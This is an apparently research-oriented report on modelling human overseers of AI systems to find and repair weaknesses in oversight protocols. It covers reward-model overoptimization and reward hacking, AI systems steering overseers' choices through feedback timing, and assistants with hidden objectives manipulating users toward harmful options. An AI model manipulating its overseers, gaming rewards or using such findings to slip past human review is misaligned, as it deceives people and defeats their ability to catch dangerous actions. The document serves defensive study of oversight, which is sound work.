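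A surrogate can also give the wrong answer because of where its data came from. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) examined a large online dataset that other researchers had used to train neural networks on risky choices. Even when one gamble was plainly better, the online participants' choices were closer to fifty-fifty than in other data. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to noisier decisions. A surrogate fitted to the online dataset would reproduce that noise when simulating professionals.

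A surrogate can still be useful slightly outside its training data, as Centaur was in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. The paper suggests this was because the task closely resembled one in Centaur's training set, participants received no feedback, and one choice didn't affect the next. The search also only had to tell competing theories apart, which takes less accuracy than estimating the size of an effect. Most oversight sessions differ from that task in at least two ways, since approvers see outcomes and carry their experience from one request to the next.

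### Picking the worst of a thousand

A search can exaggerate harm even if every condition lies within the data. Suppose 1,000 conditions each raise the rate of missed dangers by 10 percentage points. The surrogate's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the search reports the highest.

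The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The apparent worst condition therefore overstates the harm by

3.24 × 5 = 16.2 points

The search reports a harm of about 26 points, and people would show 10. The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of conditions.

| Conditions searched | Standard deviations above the mean | Overstatement in points |
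|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 24.3 |

Running more simulated sessions per condition averages out random variation between sessions, but it doesn't reduce these 5 points. They come from differences between the surrogate and people, which stay the same however often the surrogate runs.

Real conditions differ in how harmful they are, so part of what the search finds is genuine. If true harms and errors are both normally distributed, the genuine share of the apparent excess over the average condition is

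variance of true harms / (variance of true harms + variance of errors)

With a standard deviation of 5 points for both, the share is 25/50, or half. The worst of 1,000 conditions then appears 22.9 points more harmful than average but is actually 11.5 points more harmful. A transfer ratio below 1, such as the 0.76 in the two-option game, is therefore unsurprising when the search can select for the surrogate's errors.

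A surrogate's errors are rarely independent across conditions. If it misjudges a condition with thirty false alarms, it probably misjudges one with thirty-one in the same way, so 1,000 overlapping conditions offer fewer chances of an extreme error than 1,000 independent ones. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls from 16.2 to 11.5 points. The part of the error that all conditions share doesn't affect which condition ranks first, but it still shifts every estimate up or down.

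### Reward models

Reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, provide the best measurements of what happens when someone optimises too hard against a model of human judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters because they needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised chatbots against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

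They measured how far a chatbot had moved from its starting policy, its behaviour before optimisation, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers. With d as the square root of that divergence, true quality R relative to the starting policy followed one of two formulas:

best of n answers: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In the first method, the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The table applies the first formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

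| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the small reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

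They explain the curve by the same two problems that affect a search for weaknesses. Selecting on noise makes true quality rise more slowly than the score, as in the calculation above. But if the noise is normally distributed, this would never make quality fall. They expect the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better in that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

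By analogy, a light search of a surrogate would find mostly human weaknesses, and a heavier search would increasingly find weaknesses specific to the surrogate. It is not known whether simulated overseers follow the same curve. The study also uses a gold model in place of a person, so it measures how well one model stands in for another and leaves out the errors that human raters make.

Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Using a larger model doesn't remove it either. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest model still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9% with the better reward design.

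Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The derivation treats optimisation as a choice among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, much like the search over 1,000 conditions. The rule closely fitted experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest reward models. In its simplest form, the rule implies that 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. It also gives a guide to how hard to search, since a divergence much larger than log M adds risk without adding gain.

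### Training against a simulated user

The gold model doesn't show what happens with real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026). They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy trained against. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model, further trained on real users' messages.

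Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained against the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. The one trained against the simulator fitted to real messages won 58.1%.

The first assistant had looked successful in simulation, where its score with its own training partner rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the simulator fitted to real messages, its score rose only from 60.9 to 72.9, while the second assistant reached 82.5. Testing the first assistant on a simulator it had not trained with exposed much of the problem before any person was involved. The gap between the two assistants also widened as conversations with that simulator went on, which matters for oversight sessions with hundreds of requests.

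A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger simulator fitted to human messages did. Extra capacity seems to help when the simulator has human data to learn from. The study covered one small assistant, and its tests with people included only writing tasks, so the benefit could be much larger or smaller for an approver.

### Remedies and their costs

In an ensemble, researchers fit several surrogates separately and average their predictions. With five surrogates and independent errors, the standard deviation in the earlier example falls from 5 points to 2.2, and the overstatement from 16.2 to 7.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls only to about 12.6. Surrogates fitted to the same records will share many errors, so an ensemble should include different kinds of model. Each added surrogate takes more computing.

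A more cautious version uses the lowest harm that any member predicts. This removes many false findings, but it also discards a real weakness if even one member doesn't show it.

A penalty for unfamiliar inputs lowers the scores of conditions far from the recorded ones. Suppose one condition has a predicted harm of 40 points at a distance of 10 from the data, and another has 25 points at a distance of 2. With a penalty of 2 points per unit of distance, their scores are 20 and 21, so the search selects the second. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a similar penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve quality at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The larger drawback is that the search avoids unusual sessions, where some of the worst human failures may occur.

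Refitting means collecting human data under the conditions the search found, updating the surrogate and searching again. It is the only one of these remedies that adds information about people. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise final quality by β × d × log k. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. The calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Each round needs new participants, because those from the previous round have already learned from it.

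An easier precaution corrects only for selection bias. Researchers can fit one surrogate to data from half of the participants and search it, then use a second surrogate, fitted to the other half, to estimate the harm of the condition the search selects. If the two surrogates have independent errors, the search doesn't inflate the second estimate. However, each surrogate has less data, and both may be wrong in the same way about unfamiliar conditions.

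### Why a clean simulation is weak evidence

The cautious ensemble and the penalty reduce false findings by making the search flag fewer weaknesses, so they can also make it miss more real ones. A false finding leads to one unnecessary experiment with people, while a missed weakness stays in the protocol.

The worst case is a surrogate like the one in the invented example, which refuses 90% of dangerous requests whether or not false alarms came first. An adversary could try a million sequences of false alarms on it and find no effect. Using GPT-4o as a surrogate for the federal judges in Posner and Saran's experiment would similarly have hidden the judges' susceptibility to sympathy.

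Language models often lack the limits that cause human errors. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) says that current simulators show "superhuman" knowledge and fail to capture the varied ways people think. Telling a model to know less may help only partly. When Huang told GPT-6 Luna to use only what the user had shown, it corrected its own assigned beliefs less often but disputed the assistant's mistaken challenges almost as often as before.

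A short calculation shows how much reassurance a clean search provides. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a protocol has a serious weakness, and the surrogate would share that weakness with probability s. Suppose also that the search finds every weakness the surrogate has and never raises a false alarm. After a clean search, the chance that the protocol has a serious weakness is

0.3 × (1 − s) / [0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.7]

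| Chance s that the surrogate shares the weakness | Chance of a weakness after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

The number of simulated sessions doesn't appear in the formula, because the search is already perfect. Only a surrogate that shares more human weaknesses can lower the remaining risk.

Researchers can roughly estimate s by testing the surrogate on failures that experiments have found in people, such as missing more targets when targets are rare. If the surrogate reproduces only two of ten such failures, a clean result means very little. Reproducing nine is more encouraging, but a language model may have read about the well-known failures, so it could reproduce those and still lack the ones nobody has described.

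## How should a predicted weakness be confirmed and repaired?

The four-step method ends with a test on people, which needs several comparison groups, not only an ordinary one. If the test confirms the weakness, designers change the protocol and repeat the four steps.

### Three comparison groups

Suppose a surrogate predicts that reviewers miss 20% of dangerous requests in an ordinary session and 35% in a session the search put together. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers write down both figures, the exact sessions, what counts as a miss, whom they will exclude, and how they will analyse the results. Otherwise they could try several exclusion rules and report whichever one gave results closest to the surrogate's prediction.

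They then randomly assign new participants to four groups. One group gets the selected session and another gets ordinary ones. A third gets sessions that vary at random within the limits set for the search, such as a fixed number of dangerous requests. The fourth gets a session that an experienced reviewer or supervisor designed to be as hard as possible within the same limits.

The ordinary group shows whether the selected session is worse than normal work. If the random sessions are just as bad, any departure from routine causes errors and the search did no better than chance. The supervisor's session shows whether the surrogate found anything an experienced person could not have guessed. Surrogates can fail this last comparison. In the Choice Engineering Competition, for example, RaCaS, the program built on a psychological hunch, did better than every model-based entry.

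### How many reviewers?

If each reviewer makes one decision that counts, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's power). For a rise from 20% to 35%, the formula gives 3.10/0.0225, which rounds up to 138 reviewers per group, or 552 for all four groups.

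Smaller differences take many more people.

| Comparison | Miss rates | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected session and ordinary one, effect as predicted | 35% and 20% | 138 |
| Selected session and ordinary one, half the predicted effect | 27.5% and 20% | about 500 |
| Selected session and supervisor's session | 35% and 30% | about 1,400 |

The plan in the second row is safer, because a search tends to select conditions where the surrogate exaggerates the harm. The third row shows why researchers rarely settle whether a model beats a good designer. The competition's comparison of one version of RaCaS with the leading fixed schedule involved 732 people, according to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, but the size of the difference remained uncertain by several points.

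Even if the effect is as large as predicted, a study with 138 reviewers per group can establish only that it exists. The measured difference of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the transfer ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. A designer who needs to know how many dangerous requests will get through needs a larger study.

### Why repeated decisions count for less

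Decisions by the same person resemble each other, so seven reviewers making twenty decisions each provide less evidence than 140 independent decisions would. The earlier formula for panels of model judges applies here too, with decisions in place of judges and ρ as the average correlation between two decisions by the same reviewer.

If ρ = 0.3, twenty decisions from one reviewer provide as much information as three independent decisions, so each group needs 47 reviewers. With the earlier even mix of careful and careless approvers, ρ rises to 0.81 and twenty decisions provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Each group then needs 114 reviewers, only slightly fewer than if each reviewer made a single decision.

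Researchers can avoid much of this loss by having each reviewer complete both the selected and the ordinary session, in random order. Stable differences between people then cancel out. However, the first session may change how someone reviews in the second, a serious problem when the predicted weakness depends on what people have learned. In that case, the cleanest design gives each reviewer one full session and counts only their response to a single dangerous request near the end.

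### Who takes part

Most of the learning experiments described so far used paid online participants. Dezfouli and colleagues paid theirs 40 cents each, plus any small winnings. Researchers can afford 1,400 such participants per group, but these people haven't trained as reviewers and lose nothing if a dangerous request gets through.

Whether online participants can stand in for professionals depends on the weakness being tested. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how rare targets affected them, so online participants would probably show that effect. But in the war crimes case, a test on law students would have missed the influence of sympathy on federal judges. Online participants also can't show a weakness that develops only after months in the job.

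One reasonable compromise is to compare all four groups online, then repeat the most important comparison with a smaller group of trained reviewers. If the results conflict, the decision about the protocol should be based on the trained reviewers' result, provided their group was large enough to detect the effect.

### Planted test cases in live work

Airports use threat image projection (TIP) to measure how often screeners miss threats during real work. The X-ray system occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect something and learn immediately whether the system planted it. They then inspect the picture again without the added image, in case the bag contains a real threat.

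Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags and were seen by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The researchers estimated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than luck. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. A reliability of 0.9, the ideal for decisions about individuals, required 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when no screener saw that many.

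At the same rate, an approver who handles 50 requests a day would need about fourteen weeks to see 100 planted ones. A designer can pool results from many approvers to measure a protocol sooner, but can't quickly find out which approvers are unreliable.

The reliability figures also imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between two results from the same screener, so twenty results from one screener carry about as much information as fourteen independent ones. Selection, training and certification make screeners more alike, and planted images vary in difficulty, both of which lower the correlation. Approvers without common training would probably differ more from one another.

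Buser and colleagues checked whether TIP scores reflect the detection of real threats by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray inspection. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the tests, and a screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching it. But hit rates were higher in TIP than in the covert tests, so TIP is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they miss.

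One reason is that some planted images are too easy. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners examined 600 images from an airport's threat image projection system, with and without the planted threat. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it. A model fitted to the results suggests that this raised the detection rate for those threats by about 6.5 percentage points, but the overall rate by only about one point.

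The choice of bags mattered more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of uncluttered bags, detection was about 10 points lower. A smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag. For an approver, the equivalent would be a dangerous command in the middle of a complicated task. A test that plants dangerous commands only among simple requests would overstate how well the approver catches them.

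Planted cases can also become less useful over time as people learn to recognise them. The average TIP hit rate at the airport rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they had learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its library each year, so some images could have stayed in use for a long time. Approvers might recognise a small set of planted commands much sooner.

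TIP changes the job it measures, partly by design. It makes threats more common and gives screeners regular feedback, both of which should help them stay alert. The miss rate measured with TIP therefore doesn't apply to the same job without it. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe after seeing a message that TIP planted nothing in it. Because TIP recorded only hits and misses, screeners could also raise their scores by flagging more bags.

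Designers can test a surrogate's specific prediction by planting cases in reviewers' real work. If the surrogate predicts more misses after a run of false alarms, designers can plant harmless test copies of dangerous requests, randomly placing some after such runs and others at ordinary moments. Most reviewers would eventually see both. The software would have to block every planted request, whatever the reviewer decides.

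### Many simulated ratings, a few human ones

Researchers can collect fewer judgments from human raters without relying on a language model to be right. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes a two-stage sampling design in which a language model rates every item and people rate a random subset.

Suppose a model gives 2,000 outputs an average score of 7.0. People rate 65 of them, chosen at random, and score them 0.4 points lower on average than the model did. The estimated average human score for all 2,000 is then 6.6. Because the 65 are a random sample, this correction works even if the model is badly biased, though a better model makes the estimate more precise.

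The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings can predict. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a model, and N the number of model ratings. Kim's variance formula then gives the number of human ratings still needed:

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

The table uses n* = 200.

| R² | Human ratings with 2,000 model ratings | Human ratings with unlimited model ratings |
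|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.06 | 190 | 188 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |

With an R² of 0.7, Kim's example, the design saves about two thirds of the human work. A stress test might get an R² closer to 0.06. In the Covid-19 debates of Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o's errors explained only about 6% of the variation in whether people were wrong about the same claims. At that level, 2,000 model verdicts would replace ten human ones.

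Researchers can further reduce the number of human ratings they need by collecting more of them where the model predicts people poorly. In another of Kim's examples, the model predicts human ratings well for half of 1,000 items (R² = 0.8) and poorly for the rest (R² = 0.3). The best allocation uses 33 human ratings from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total, while a poor allocation needs 195 for the same precision.

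The researchers have to estimate R² in a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, the main study will be too small. The design also treats human ratings as the standard. This suits someone who wants to know how people will rate a set of outputs, including any mistakes people make, but it can't show whether those ratings are correct. The design is also hard to use with approvers, because their response to one request depends on earlier requests.

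### Changing the protocol

Once tests on people have confirmed a weakness, designers can change overseers' workload, their training, or the information they see, depending on the cause. If reviewers miss dangerous requests after false alarms even in the first ten minutes, shorter sessions won't help much, but fewer false alarms might. If two different actions produce the same description, as in one case from Kodathala and colleagues, the prompt needs more information.

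Training is the least predictable of the three. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make raters behave more like the model that a training algorithm assumes, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants compared short routes in a simple delivery game, where a vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for a coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

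The partial return model of preferences adds up the points earned along each route, while the regret model measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Suppose that on one route the driver makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1, and on another makes three moves straight towards the goal, for a total of −3. A rater who follows partial return prefers the first route, but one who follows regret prefers the second, because the first leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal for only two more points.

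In one experiment, the researchers displayed either the partial return or the regret beside each route, and participants' choices moved significantly closer to the corresponding model. This isn't possible in real training, where nobody knows the true scores. In a second experiment, they taught participants to work out one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. Teaching either quantity brought choices closer to the intended model (p < 0.01).

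Each group had only ten people, who each compared 50 pairs of routes, and the significance test used individual comparisons. If comparisons by the same person resemble each other, the p-values overstate the evidence. Closer agreement with a model also didn't always improve the final result. An algorithm learned good driving more often from people trained in regret than from untrained people, but people trained in partial return gave it comparatively poor data.

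The researchers then trained participants in the delivery game and tested them in a different game with a spaceship. Training in partial return still worked, but training in regret had no significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder method and then a new game tired participants, and those in that group reported more trouble concentrating. A repair can therefore make overseers' work harder and create a new weakness. Rewording the question that raters answered was less work for them, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

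Training of this kind can also increase fidelity by making people behave more like the surrogate, instead of changing the surrogate to match them. This is useful only if the surrogate represents good oversight. Training approvers to behave like a surrogate that misses 20% of dangerous requests would make the test more accurate without improving oversight.

### Refitting and searching again

After a repair, the surrogate still models how people worked under the old protocol, so researchers need new human data to refit it before they search again. Dezfouli and colleagues suggested such a loop in 2020 and conjectured that it would often converge, but they didn't try it.

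Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, ran a loop of this kind with 1,400 people. Each participant predicted the next outcome in a sequence of 50 binary outcomes. Four adjustable numbers determined the type of sequence. The researchers fitted a small recurrent network to people's predictions, searched for the sequence type on which the network did worst relative to a near-ideal learner, tested 100 new people on it, and refitted the network to all the data.

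Godara and colleagues began with sequences that had no pattern beyond how often 1 appeared. The search then chose sequences that almost always alternated between 0 and 1. The surrogate network predicted that people would do badly on these because its training data contained no alternation, but people did better than it predicted, as they did in every later round. The search was finding gaps in the surrogate more than weaknesses in people, which suited the researchers' aim of building a better model of human prediction.

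By the sixth round, refitting hardly changed what the network predicted for the newest sequence type. Its largest errors on sequence types outside its training data were smaller than those of networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen types. A few rounds of searching and refitting can therefore improve a surrogate efficiently, at least in a task with four adjustable numbers. An approval protocol has many more adjustable parts, including the wording of every prompt.

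The result means that the first failures a new surrogate shows in a stress test may be poor evidence of how people behave. A designer who repaired the protocol after each failure, without testing people first, could spend months on problems that don't exist.

The repaired protocol needs to be tested on people in at least three kinds of session: the one that exposed the weakness, ordinary ones, and whichever one the new search selects. Ordinary sessions matter because a repair can cause different errors. For example, the cards that Kodathala and colleagues tested also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

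Showing that a weakness is gone also takes more reviewers than finding it. Finding the original 15-point difference took 138 reviewers per group. Suppose the repair has worked perfectly, and reviewers now miss 20% of dangerous requests in both the selected and the ordinary session. Researchers would need about 790 reviewers per group to show that the miss rate in the selected session is no more than 5 points higher, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

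### Detecting steering while a system is in use

Even a repaired protocol could fail if an AI system adapts to individual overseers and uses the timing of feedback to steer their choices. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes detecting this by fitting a recurrent network with only four hidden units to a person's choices.

A network that small is simple enough to analyse directly by finding its fixed points, the preferences at which it would settle if the same event kept happening. In the two-option game, the fixed point for choosing a particular option and getting no reward was −0.24 in ordinary sessions and +1.11 in sessions with an adversary. These log-odds correspond to a 44% and a 75% probability of choosing one of the options. The fixed points for rewarded choices didn't change significantly. To monitor a system, an auditor would calculate the no-reward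 fixed point for each user and flag any user whose fixed point moved outside the normal range.

George and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.60 between a person's baseline fixed point and their susceptibility to steering. They classify 36% of people as resistant, and these people had almost no preference between the options at baseline.

The abstracts don't name a dataset, but the two tasks (the two-option game and the go/no-go task), the adversaries trained by reinforcement learning, and the type of recurrent network used for comparison all match the work of Dezfouli and colleagues, who made their data public. The study is therefore probably a new analysis of that data. If so, it isn't independent evidence that steering works, and it involved no overseers.

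The claim about individuals would also remain uncertain. In Dezfouli and colleagues' sessions, different people played the ordinary and adversarial versions of the two-option game, so nobody had a separate baseline from before the steering. Predicting who is susceptible would require the same people to play an ordinary session first and an adversarial one later.

Arithmetic may also explain part of the correlation. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, people who start high have more room to fall and people who start low have more room to rise. If two scores were unrelated and had the same spread, the correlation between the first score and the change would be −0.71, with a slope of −1. The reported values are −0.60 and −0.86.

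Detection has not been tested in real use. An overseer's preferences can also shift because they are tired, have learned something or have started a different kind of work, and the method would have to distinguish these changes from steering. Even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem. Suppose an auditor monitors 10,000 overseers, an AI system is steering 100 of them, and the method catches all 100 but also flags 5% of the rest. The auditor would then have to investigate 595 people, of whom about one in six is being steered.

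## Is it ethical to model overseers and search for their weaknesses?

Modeling overseers to find their weaknesses is usually ethical if whoever runs the search can fix the oversight protocol and protects the people whose decisions were modeled. The main objections are that researchers have to deceive participants, that others could misuse the tools, and that employers could use the results to monitor reviewers or blame them for a protocol's faults.

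### The case for searching

Simulation moves most of the harmful trials from people to software, which Dezfouli and colleagues count as an advantage of their approach. If they had chosen their adversary for the two-option game by testing people, the same 324,000 sessions would have cost about $130,000 in basic pay.

A participant in that game could lose only a few cents. An approver who spent an afternoon in a session designed to make them careless might remain careless at work, so sparing approvers such sessions is more beneficial than sparing participants the game.

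The other argument is that people will run into an undiscovered weakness anyway once the protocol is in use. Suppose a weakness raises the share of dangerous requests that approvers miss from 20% to 35%, as in the earlier example, and 10,000 approvers each meet one such request a year under the conditions that trigger it. The weakness would cause 1,500 extra misses a year. A test would expose 138 reviewers to those conditions once, with the dangerous command disabled so that a miss does no damage. Testing is clearly better, but only if someone changes the protocol afterward. Otherwise the 1,500 misses still happen, and the test has also produced a description of how to cause them.

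### Testing people without telling them everything

A confirmation test usually has to hide part of its purpose, because reviewers who know that researchers are counting the commands they miss will look harder for them. Ethics boards generally allow this if the question is important, no design that disclosed everything could answer it, the risk to participants is small, and the researchers explain the study afterwards (the debriefing). Participants should then be able to withdraw their data, since they agreed to take part without knowing the full purpose.

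*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 participants. They imagined having a purchase to make or an emotional problem to deal with. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, then talked to an AI assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again. Each person did this for three scenarios.

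All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. One was neutral and tried to help, the second had a hidden objective to promote one of the harmful options, and the third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people shifted to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% (35.8% in the abstract) | 12.8% |
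| Hidden objective | 61.4% (62.3% in the abstract) | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's results section and abstract give different values for two of the purchase figures, but either set supports the same conclusion. The percentages include people who switched from one harmful option to another, not only those who started with the good one. The significance tests also assumed that the 699 responses were independent, although each person gave three. With about 39 people in each group, that assumption is unlikely to explain gaps of 24 to 33 percentage points.

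The team excluded people who reported a current physical or mental illness. Each scenario was hypothetical and began with a ready-made question, so participants didn't risk their own money or have to reveal personal troubles. The team told participants that the study was about personalised AI-assisted decision-making, which was true but left out the hidden objective. Afterwards, the team explained the real purpose, identified the best option in each scenario, said why the others could be harmful, and invited anyone who felt ill effects to get in touch. The University of Hong Kong's ethics committee approved the study.

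The debriefing was important because many participants would otherwise have left believing that the assistant had advised them well. In comments on their overall impressions, only 13% and 29% of people in the two manipulated purchase groups mentioned signs of a hidden motive, and only 8% and 10% did in the corresponding emotional groups. Between 76% and 87% of people in these four groups found the assistant helpful.

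The safeguards also make the results harder to apply. Screening may have removed the people most at risk, and participants may have thought less carefully about an imaginary purchase than they would about a real one. Similarly, in a test of approvers, a dangerous command that the researchers have disabled may not look quite like a real one.

The paper's ethics section doesn't mention offering to delete participants' data, although participants may have been offered this. Such an offer would do little harm to most studies. Suppose reviewers miss 35% of dangerous requests in the selected session and 20% in the ordinary one. If a quarter of those who missed one withdraw out of embarrassment, the measured rates fall to 29% and 16%, and the difference shrinks only from 15 points to 13. Researchers can report how many people withdrew from each group so that readers can judge whether this affected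 the result.

Oversight tests often need less deception than this trial did. Reviewers can agree in advance to see planted cases without knowing when they will appear, as airport screeners do. The warning may make them more alert, so the measured miss rates could be lower than those in ordinary work. But every group gets the same warning, so the comparison between groups is still fair.

Debriefing is harder in a workplace, because the first reviewers to hear the explanation can tell colleagues who haven't been tested yet. Researchers could ask the ethics board to let them delay the full explanation until the last session. A delay of a week is easier to justify than a delay of a year.

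### Tools that attackers could use

Simulation lets someone who wants to manipulate overseers practise, as a researcher can, without testing on large numbers of people, any of whom might notice and complain. When the study by Dezfouli and colleagues came out, Jon Whittle, director of the research group where Dezfouli worked, called proper governance "critical", according to CSIRO. The announcement mentioned Australia's general AI ethics framework but proposed no rules for this kind of research.

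Research teams have mostly chosen to be open about this work. Dezfouli and colleagues published anonymised records of their participants' choices, and their paper describes how they trained the adversaries. Publishing the records has probably already helped defenders, since George and colleagues' proposed method for detecting steering appears to rely on them.

*Learning to Lie* made the details of its attack on human-AI teams public and open source. The paper argues that the attack is largely ineffective outside the laboratory because it needs prompt and accurate information about who was right. Nobody has tested that claim, and some real work does provide such information. A software team, for example, may learn from automated tests within minutes whether its code works. Slow feedback would make the attack harder to plan, but the paper suggests that it could also increase the damage, because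 people would take longer to stop trusting the assistant.

Sabour and colleagues published the prompts for their manipulative assistants but require a justification and a usage agreement from anyone requesting their data and code. They argue that the prompts give a malicious reader little help, because the list of tactics added almost nothing to the effect of the hidden objective. This argument is reasonable for the list but weaker for the rest of the prompt. The trial didn't test a hidden objective alone, because even the simpler assistant had a points system and instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality.

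How much a published tool helps an attacker depends largely on how closely it matches a system in use. In simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues, adversaries lost most of their effect on a kind of learner they hadn't been trained on. An adversary trained on people choosing between two squares would therefore probably be little use against a bank's approval protocol, but one trained on the bank's own reviewers could be very useful to an attacker. The openness that suits laboratory games is therefore a poor precedent for tests of live systems.

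For those, researchers could release their findings in stages, as security researchers often do with software flaws. They would first tell the organisation that runs the protocol and give it a fixed time to make repairs. They would then publish the test's design, the size of the effect and the repair, and share the surrogate or the adversary only with researchers who accept conditions on its use.

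Restricted release makes it harder for outsiders to check the result, and an organisation may be tempted to keep an embarrassing finding quiet, so the deadline matters. Human weaknesses also take longer to fix than most software flaws. A company can send out a software update overnight, but changing a protocol and retraining reviewers may take months, and the underlying human tendency will still be there. Some details may therefore have to stay restricted for longer than in software security.

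### What an employer could do with the records

A manager could use the records behind a surrogate to rank reviewers or justify dismissing them. An AI system or an outsider could use the same records to find the reviewers who are easiest to steer, although George and colleagues showed that such predictions are still uncertain.

The trial by Sabour and colleagues shows how easily a person's profile can become part of manipulating them. All three assistants, one neutral and two manipulative, received each participant's scores from a personality questionnaire. The team considered this realistic because AI systems can already infer such traits fairly well. Since the neutral assistant had the scores too, the trial can't show how much they helped the manipulative ones.

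Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that predict harmful shifts. In the purchase scenarios, lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts (p = 0.03), while the associations with unemployment and trust in AI were weaker (p = 0.08 and p = 0.09). The model included many other traits, so at least one of these associations could easily be due to chance. An employer who used such results to decide who may review would be judging people on sensitive characteristics with very little evidence.

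One way to protect the people being modeled is to fit a hierarchical model, keep the distribution of parameters across the group, and delete each person's own estimates. Researchers can still simulate a mix of careful and careless approvers from that distribution.

Group figures can still expose individuals when groups are small. Imagine that ten reviewers, each handling the same number of dangerous requests, miss 20% of them on average. One reviewer leaves, and the average for the other nine over the same period is 17%. Anyone who sees both figures can work out that the person who left had missed

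10 × 20% − 9 × 17% = 47%

A minimum group size doesn't prevent this if two published groups differ by only one person, so whoever releases the figures has to compare each new release with earlier ones.

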